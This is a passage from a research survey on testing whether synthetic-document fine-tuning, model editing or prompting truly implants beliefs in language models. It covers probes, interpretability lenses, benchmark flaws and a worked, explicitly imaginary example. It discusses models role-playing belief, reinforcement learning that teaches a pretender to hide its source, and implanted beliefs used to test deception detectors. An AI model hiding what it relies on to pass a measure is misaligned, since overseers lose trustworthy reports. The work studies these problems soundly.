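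The probe may not separate belief from role-play, because it classified the false fact as true even in prompted models, which often gave up the fact when challenged. It may detect what the model is treating as true in the current context, which could include the premises of a story. When Slocum and colleagues told the models to doubt what they had learned, the probe's results fell more for prompted facts than for SDF facts, which fits this explanation. Running the probe on a model that has been told to pretend would test it directly, but their pretence control seems to cover only behavior.

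The probes also worked less well on chats than on multiple-choice questions. On chats, they often favored the false answer even in the unmodified model, so they do not meet the condition Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity. The experiment did not test another of their conditions, use, which would require changing the hidden state along w and checking whether the answers change.

Training on false facts can make a probe harder to interpret. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that such training makes truth less linearly separable, so no single direction divides true from false statements as cleanly as before. A probe might then classify an implanted fact as true partly because it has become worse at telling true statements from false ones. Requiring the probe to classify the original answer as false gives some protection against this, and also testing it on false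 statements that the documents never mentioned would give more.

### Probes that look for implanted facts

An ordinary probe is trained on general knowledge and then used to classify the implanted facts. In a much stricter test, Slocum and colleagues also trained the probe on implanted falsehoods labeled as false. They call this adversarial probing because it searches for any direction that separates the implanted facts from the truth.

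They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and also included 20 subjects they had not implanted. For each of these 60 subjects, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out, so the probe couldn't memorize the subject it had to judge. The implanted true facts kept it from labeling everything from the synthetic documents as false.

Most of the false facts failed this test. The exceptions were three of the five about events before the model's training cutoff and all of those about events after it. The model had no original answer to replace for the later events, so the three about earlier events are the only real corrections that this probe could not distinguish from ordinary knowledge. When the researchers left the implanted true facts out of the probe's training, some of the facts about earlier events still passed, but the probe flagged more of them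 than before, evidently because the synthetic documents had left a trace of their own.

A harder version would use the model itself as the detector. Researchers could teach it 100 false facts, train it to identify 50 of them as false, and test whether it also identified the other 50 as false.

### Why a detectable fact may still be believed

A probe can succeed by finding any difference between two groups of statements, and doubt is only one possible difference. Similarly, people can often tell which beliefs they acquired last week without doubting those beliefs.

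To examine what their adversarial probe had found, Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states down into components that people can often interpret. They looked at the 20 components most closely aligned with the probe. Some responded to conspiracy theories and errors of geography, as expected if the probe detected falsehood. Others responded to words for what is normal, cautious or traditional, and these counted towards "true". Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe relied on the frequency of words like "surprising" in the synthetic documents, the quirk mentioned above. The implanted true facts should have prevented this if their documents had the same quirk, but documents about false claims may well have presented those claims as more surprising.

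One component responded to hypothetical questions, such as how much helium would lift an elephant, and counted towards "false". This is the finding closest to role-play, because the model may store some implanted facts as suppositions. The component could also be responding to the subject matter of the facts. The study's main list of false facts includes bees that break the sound barrier, a claim that would resemble a hypothetical question however firmly the model believed it.

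Narrow training also leaves traces that have nothing to do with truth. Minder and colleagues compared models before and after training on ordinary web text unrelated to the training subject. At each of the first five token positions they averaged the difference

δ = h(after) − h(before)

over 10,000 texts, then decoded it into words. In a model trained on false baking advice, the words included "Culinary". An agent based on GPT-5 received such decodings, along with text generated by adding δ to the model's hidden states. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 models, 20 of which SDF had produced. Without this information, an agent that could put 50 prompts to each model managed 39%.

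Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Since every training document concerns the same subject, the model can predict them better by keeping that subject always active. When they undid the change along δ, the models predicted the training documents less well, and two of the three models tested predicted ordinary text better. Mixing in one ordinary text for every ten synthetic documents greatly reduced the traces, though in a small Llama model it also weakened the implanted belief. Slocum and colleagues left ordinary text out of their adversarial experiment to save computing time, so their model probably had strong traces. But a model with strong traces of baking may still believe what it has learned about baking.

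### A model trained to believe its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger wanted their model to treat a fact placed in a tagged slot in its prompt as its own knowledge, instead of playing a model that believes it. The high scores for unseen facts described above could not show whether they had succeeded, because a model might learn to follow the tag without believing the fact. So they also looked for signs of disbelief inside the network.

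Their tool was the *Jacobian lens*, a refinement of the logit lens. Before decoding a hidden state into words, it multiplies the state by a matrix J, which estimates how a change at that layer would affect the final state:

scores = U · norm(J h)

Here, norm is the model's usual final rescaling and U converts the result into a score for each word. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-scoring words were terms like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table shows the average count over layers 16 to 28 of Qwen3-8B, measured at the end of the tag, when the model has just read the whole fact.

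| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | The same fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | False facts from other models' training | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False, not seen in training | 0.013 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |

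The original model is a useful comparison because it sometimes goes along with a tagged falsehood, usually citing the prompt as its source. It did so in about 30% of responses in one test. The lens still showed clear signs of falsity, although the average includes facts that the model rejected. The lens may therefore distinguish some kinds of playing along from belief, which the four behavioral tests did not. Sutradhar and Roger also fitted a new lens to each trained model and got the same results, so the low counts don't come from using a lens fitted before the model was changed.

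A low count can still have a cause other than belief. For a separate set of false statements placed in the system prompt without a tag, the count was 1.74 in the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. Inside the tag, it was almost zero. Training had therefore weakened the signs of falsity in general, and the model may also have learned not to assess whatever is in the tag. Role-play could lower the count too, just as someone absorbed in a novel doesn't keep thinking that it is false. As with the truth probes, there is no control in which a model is explicitly told to pretend.

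The behavioral results also suggest a shallower belief than the lens does. In a test with 80 facts, a user twice insisted that the model was wrong. The trained model held to the false fact in only 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on documents about a single fact resisted better. The lens results had almost no correlation with which facts the trained model defended. However, giving in to a user can be sycophancy rather than a sign of weak belief, so a fair comparison would apply the same pressure to facts from pretraining.

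Model size may also be a limit. A version with 27 billion parameters followed about 90% of the tagged facts, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger describe most of its apparent belief as tag-following. A more capable model may be better at tracking where a claim came from.

### Training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning to reduce these citations. A response received a reward of 1 if it treated the fact as true and never named the tag or the system prompt as the source, even in its reasoning, and 0 otherwise. They used almost the same rule to measure belief.

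Suppose that before this training, 90% of a believer's responses would pass the measure but only 10% of a pretender's, because pretenders usually reveal their source. (These numbers are invented.) If belief and pretence were equally likely at the outset, a pass would raise the probability of belief to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

The reward also teaches a pretender to hide the source. If 80% of its responses now pass, against 95% for a believer, the probability after a pass is only

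0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8) ≈ 54%

The score has gone up while the evidence it provides has almost disappeared.

Their unsuccessful attempts show how easily this happens. One early reward gave partial credit for referring to the prompt indirectly. Belief reached 95%, but 78 to 93% of the believing answers to direct questions about unseen facts cited the prompt. In another run, the model scored 100% after it had almost stopped writing out its reasoning, so it had few chances to mention the prompt. The final version avoided these failures, partly because it also rewarded the model for answering unrelated questions as it had before.

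Measures that the reward did not target are better evidence of what the final training changed. The model defended the fact in 55% of conversations, up from 47%. It did slightly worse than before on questions that took the true fact for granted. The lens showed almost no falsity before or after, so it can't show that belief deepened. The clearest change was that the model cited the prompt less often, which is what it was rewarded for.

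### Does training on documents settle what a model believes?

Researchers who build lie detectors need models whose beliefs they already know, and SDF seems to provide them. They could implant a false fact, train the model to deny it, and check whether the detector flags the denial. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that researchers would still have to find out whether the model believes the fact, with only the methods they would use for any other belief. Training the model to deny the fact makes this harder, because its answers can no longer confirm the belief.

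The paper also argues that a belief's content mostly determines how much the belief depends on context, however the model acquired it. Slocum and colleagues' results support this, since the same procedure worked far better for recent events than for the law of gravity. Each fact therefore needs its own test, even in a model known to have gone through SDF.

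## How to design a test and read its result

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, has its headquarters in Geneva. Suppose a researcher tries to make a model believe that the headquarters are in Vienna by training it on synthetic documents that say so, then needs to test whether it worked. This example and the results below are imaginary. The steps would be much the same for a direct edit or a prompt.

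### Before the correction

The model must have learned the original answer before the edit, and one prompt is not enough to establish that. Unedited GPT-J usually assigns CounterFact's original answers a higher probability than the targets, but Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, found that GPT-J had learned the original answer in only 8% of their CounterFact samples, and Llama-2-7b-chat in 18%. Most of those edits therefore had no learned answer to override. For the WMO, the researcher should ask in several wordings, sample several answers to each, and include a question that depends on the location, such as which currency the cafés near the head office take. If the unedited model doesn't answer Swiss francs, its failure to answer euros after the edit means little.

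A true correction can mislead a test because the model may already know it. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that unedited Llama-2-7B scored between 37% and 61% on three common editing datasets. They therefore built HalluEditBench from questions that each model gets wrong. They turned Wikidata facts into questions, found over 12,000 errors for each of three models, and tested editing methods on about 2,000 of those errors per model.

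One form of fine-tuning scored almost 100% on the older datasets but only about 60% on HalluEditBench with two of the models. Removing questions the model could already answer can't explain this drop, because a method that scores 100% on all questions also scores 100% on the ones the model initially got wrong. The new questions must be harder, or the scoring must be stricter.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) filters its questions in the same way, on the reasoning that any later success must come from the edit. That reasoning is fair for the exact question used in the filter. But in HalluEditBench, unedited models correctly answered some reworded and multi-step questions about facts they had just got wrong, so a comparison with the unedited model is still needed.

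### What should change and what should stay

The researcher should write down the expected answers before training. The description behind the documents has to include any details that affect those answers but are missing from the correction itself. For example, if the WMO had moved to Vienna in 2015, "Geneva" would still be the right answer for 1990. Here, the description says that the WMO has always been in Vienna.

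| Test | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | To which city would I post a letter to the WMO's head office? | Vienna |
| Choice | Is the WMO's head office in Geneva or Vienna? | Vienna, whichever comes first |
| Negation | True or false: the WMO's head office is not in Vienna. | False |
| Consequence | Which currency do cafés near the WMO's head office take? | Euros |
| Challenge | The user objects twice, citing reliable sources | Still Vienna |
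| No change | Where is the World Health Organization's head office? | Geneva |
| No change | What does the WMO do? | As before |

The last two rows are easy to neglect. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, studied editors that keep new facts in a separate memory and must decide whether a stored fact applies to a question. For 1,689 questions from three benchmarks, Singh tried every action available to such an editor: reciting the stored answer, reasoning from retrieved text, or ignoring the edit. Ignoring the edit was never the only right choice. A fixed rule that always used the edit scored 78.74%, the same as picking the best action every time, so an editor couldn't score higher on these questions by ignoring some edits. When Singh deleted the relevant edit from the memory for half of the questions, ignoring the memory became the only right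 choice for 52 of them.

CounterFact tests specificity with questions about other subjects, whereas HalluEditBench uses questions about the edited subject. For example, after an edit to a model's answer about the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago, one question is about the country's capital. On two of the three models, five of the seven editing methods left fewer than 40% of these answers unchanged.

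The questions should also cover facts that the editing method did not train on. Sutradhar and Roger used a numerical measure of similarity in meaning to exclude test facts that were too close to any training fact. For the WMO, the researcher could search the training documents for "euro". If one of them mentions staff paying for lunch in euros, the question about cafés tests memory rather than inference.

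Short questions can also miss problems that appear over a whole paragraph. Rosati and colleagues had edited models write one article about the edited subject and another about something closely connected. For an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the second article would be about the Champ de Mars, the park next to the tower. A rating model then scored the articles from 1 to 7 on how far they were written as though the edit were true. After ROME edits on CounterFact, GPT-J passed the short-question test 84% of the time, but its articles averaged only 2.8. Llama-2-7b-chat passed 97% of the time, and its articles averaged 5.6. Without an edit, the averages were 1.1 for GPT-J and 1.2 for Llama-2-7b-chat. One article written after a MEMIT edit credited the iPod to Nintendo and, in the next sentence, to Apple.

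Across all their samples, no short-test score had a correlation above 0.17 with any long-form score, and the correlation between success on the short test and consistency with the edit in the article was 0.10. Noisy ratings probably explain part of this. But the rating model's scores for consistency with the edit had a correlation of 0.74 with human scores, so a strong link should still have been visible. It would therefore be worth also asking the model for a visitor's guide to the WMO.

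### Four models, one set of questions

The trained model needs three others for comparison:

- The unedited model shows how often the expected answers appear anyway.
- An unedited model with an instruction to pretend shows which tests role-play can pass. (On one set of belief tests, as described above, such a model scored 100%.)
- A separate copy, trained by the same method on a true correction, shows what the method achieves when the new fact fits everything else the model knows. The International Organisation of Vine and Wine really did move from Paris to Dijon, so it would suit a model that still answers "Paris".

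Before making any comparison, the researcher should check that the trained model is the one answering. Singh found that one setting in EasyEdit, a popular model-editing toolkit, restores the old weights before the editing function finishes, so questions asked afterwards go to the unedited model.

Suppose each model answers each question 20 times, and the table shows how many answers match the expected one. The questions in the last column are about the wine organization.

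| Test | Unedited | Pretending | Trained on Vienna | Trained on Dijon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 0 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Choice | 1 | 20 | 17 | 18 |
| Negation | 3 | 17 | 9 | 10 |
| Consequence | 2 | 19 | 6 | 17 |
| Challenge | 0 | 5 | 15 | 16 |

The trained model and the pretending model both did well on the rewording and choice tests, so these results don't separate belief from role-play. The challenge test gives some evidence of belief, because the pretending model usually gave in and the trained model usually didn't. A pretending model that gave in less often would weaken that evidence.

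The 9 out of 20 on negation is close to the true correction's 10, so the model evidently has trouble with "not" whichever fact it has learned. The consequence test is more worrying. The method can install a fact that the model goes on to use, as it did for Dijon, but the model mostly still answers that cafés near the WMO take francs. However, naming the region around Dijon may be easier than working out a currency, and all 20 samples come from one question. The researcher would want to test several consequences of each fact, and many more facts.

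### Subtracting the unedited model's score

Taking the unedited model's score into account can change a ranking. The percentages below come from Huang and colleagues' test of a fine-tuning method that limits how much the weights can change.

| Dataset | Unedited | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio | 61.35 | 66.70 | 5.35 |
| WikiData (recent facts) | 47.40 | 56.30 | 8.90 |
| ZsRE | 37.49 | 53.82 | 16.33 |

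The method raises scores most on ZsRE and least on WikiBio, even though the final score is highest on WikiBio and lowest on ZsRE. A dataset with a lower starting score has more room to improve, but dividing each gain by that room (100 minus the unedited score) leaves the order unchanged, with 14% for WikiBio, 17% for the third dataset and 26% for ZsRE.

Singh's results for ROME on RippleEdits change similarly when compared with the unedited models' scores. ROME raised GPT-J's score from 0.074 to 0.131 but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.152 to 0.145. The edited scores alone make Qwen look slightly easier to edit.

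The small loss on Qwen is also the net result of two large changes. ROME raised the score for consequences of the edit from 4% to 16% and lowered the score for facts that should stay the same from 37% to 11%. These changes nearly cancel out in the overall score, which is a weighted average in which consequences count twice as much. It is better to subtract the baseline separately for each kind of question.

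### Marking the answers

The scoring method can also change how editors rank. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, scored the same edits to GPT-J in three ways. On CounterFact, MEMIT ranked first of four editors when they compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, third when they searched the generated text for the target, and last when they checked the target token by token. Putting the new facts in the prompt ranked first on the other two measures. The comparison of two probabilities is still in use. *Moir* (2026), which proposes a new editor, reports a version that averages over tokens so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage.

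Searching a reply for the target answer can also produce false matches. One prompt asked where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, and the target was "Rome". The model wrote about his years in the Italian Parliament and then, in a new paragraph, wrote that he was born in Rome. The search counted this reply as a success. Pohl and colleagues found that such false matches became more common once replies were longer than about 30 tokens.

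A language model can act as the judge instead, but the choice of model matters. On 200 examples that people had also marked, Qwen2.5-32B agreed with their marks 90 to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 88 to 92% for text search and 63 to 76% for the smaller Mistral-7B. Some questions are also much harder to judge than others. In Rosati and colleagues' survey, even the human raters agreed only weakly with one another overall.

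If a judge accepts a share s of the good answers and rejects a share c of the bad ones, a true success rate p appears as

observed = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c)

If s and c are both 0.9, a model that never succeeds appears to succeed 10% of the time, and an observed success rate of 70% corresponds to a true rate of 75%. The researcher can estimate s and c by marking a sample by hand.

The researcher can give the judge a description of each version of the world, without saying which is true, and ask which one the answer fits. Sutradhar and Roger did this, and it keeps the judge from marking "Vienna" wrong just because it is false. They also counted every question for every model, but Slocum and colleagues left out refusals when they asked directly about events after the model's training data ended. The unmodified model refused about 50% of those questions, and the finetuned one 20%. If 60% of the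 unmodified model's remaining answers and 90% of the finetuned model's fitted the false fact, the gap would be 30 points. As shares of all questions, those answers would be 30% and 72%, a gap of 42 points.

In multiple-choice questions, the order of the options can also affect the score. Suppose a model favors the target on 40% of facts and otherwise picks the first option. It scores 40% if the target always comes second, 100% if it always comes first and 70% if the order is random. Asking each question in both orders and counting only the facts where the model picks the target both times recovers the 40%. Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o to list the right answer first when it wrote their questions, but its position varies in their published examples, so they presumably shuffled the options later.

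Yes-or-no questions also need care. In HalluEditBench's challenge test, the user insists that the model was wrong and asks again, for up to ten rounds, whether the corrected fact is true. The right answer is always "Yes", so a model that says yes to everything would appear to hold to the correction in every round.

### Scoring each fact

*Beyond Local Edits* (2026) sets out the usual scoring formulas, which average the scores for each kind of question over all the facts. These averages can't show whether the same facts fail on every kind of question.

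Suppose the researcher tests 200 corrections like the one about the WMO, and the model passes each of the five tests on 90% of them. Each test then has 20 failures, or 100 altogether. If every failure falls on a different fact, 100 facts fail something and only 50% pass all five tests. If the same 20 facts fail every test, 90% pass them all. If failures are independent, the share is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

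or about 118 facts. In general, when pᵢ is the pass rate on test i,

1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ share passing every test ≤ the smallest pᵢ

(with a minimum of zero). These cases call for different responses. At 90%, the method works fully for most facts and fails for an identifiable group, perhaps the least plausible ones. At 50%, half of the corrections fail at least one test, and no single test reveals more than a fifth of them.

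The share of corrected facts that pass all five tests needs to be compared with the share for facts the model learned in pretraining, or for true corrections made by the same method. A low share can come from the judge's errors rather than from shallow corrections. If the judge wrongly fails one good answer in ten, and its errors are independent, even a faultless model will pass all five tests on only 59% of facts. If 62% of the comparison facts pass all five, 59% is close to normal. With 200 facts, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, and asking more questions about the same facts would reduce it only slightly.

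The tester also has to set the pass mark for each fact in advance. If it is 15 answers out of 20, the WMO correction passes three tests and fails negation and consequence. The Dijon correction also fails negation, so a count that requires passing every test would exclude it too, even though the correction is true.

### What each pattern leaves open

Most patterns of results have more than one explanation, and an extra control can often narrow them down.

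| Pattern | Explanations it leaves open | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Passes paraphrases, fails negation | The correction only links a name to a word; the model handles "not" badly for all facts; the new answer has an unusually high probability | The same negated questions about ordinary facts with equally high probabilities |
| Gives the new fact, fails its consequences | The model still reasons from the old fact; it can't do the second step; the consequence doesn't really follow | Two-step questions about unedited facts |
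| Gives the new answer freely, picks the old one from a list | The old answer still has a hold; the model favors one position; training damaged its use of the format | Both orders, and similar choices about unedited facts |
| Returns to the old answer after reading a text | Stored knowledge resurfaces; the model copies from the text; it updates reasonably on evidence | A text naming a third answer, and the same test on ordinary facts |
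| Gives in when the user objects | The belief is weak; the model gives in to users about everything | The same objections to facts from pretraining |
| Passes everything, as does the pretending model | Belief; role-play | Tests that make pretence costly, and measurements inside the network |
| Passes everything, but also puts the World Health Organization in Vienna | The new answer has spread too far; the model has lost related facts | More neighbors, compared with the unedited model's answers |
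| Gives the old answer on every test | The correction never took hold; a memory-based editor ignored it; the software tested the unedited model | The exact prompt used for the edit, and a check that the weights changed |
| Gives neither answer | The correction destroyed the old fact without replacing it; the model has general damage; the judge or text search missed good answers | Unrelated questions, and marking a sample by hand |
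| Passes each test on most facts, but few facts pass them all | Different corrections have different gaps; answers vary by chance; the judge makes scattered errors | A repeat of the tests, and the same count for ordinary facts |
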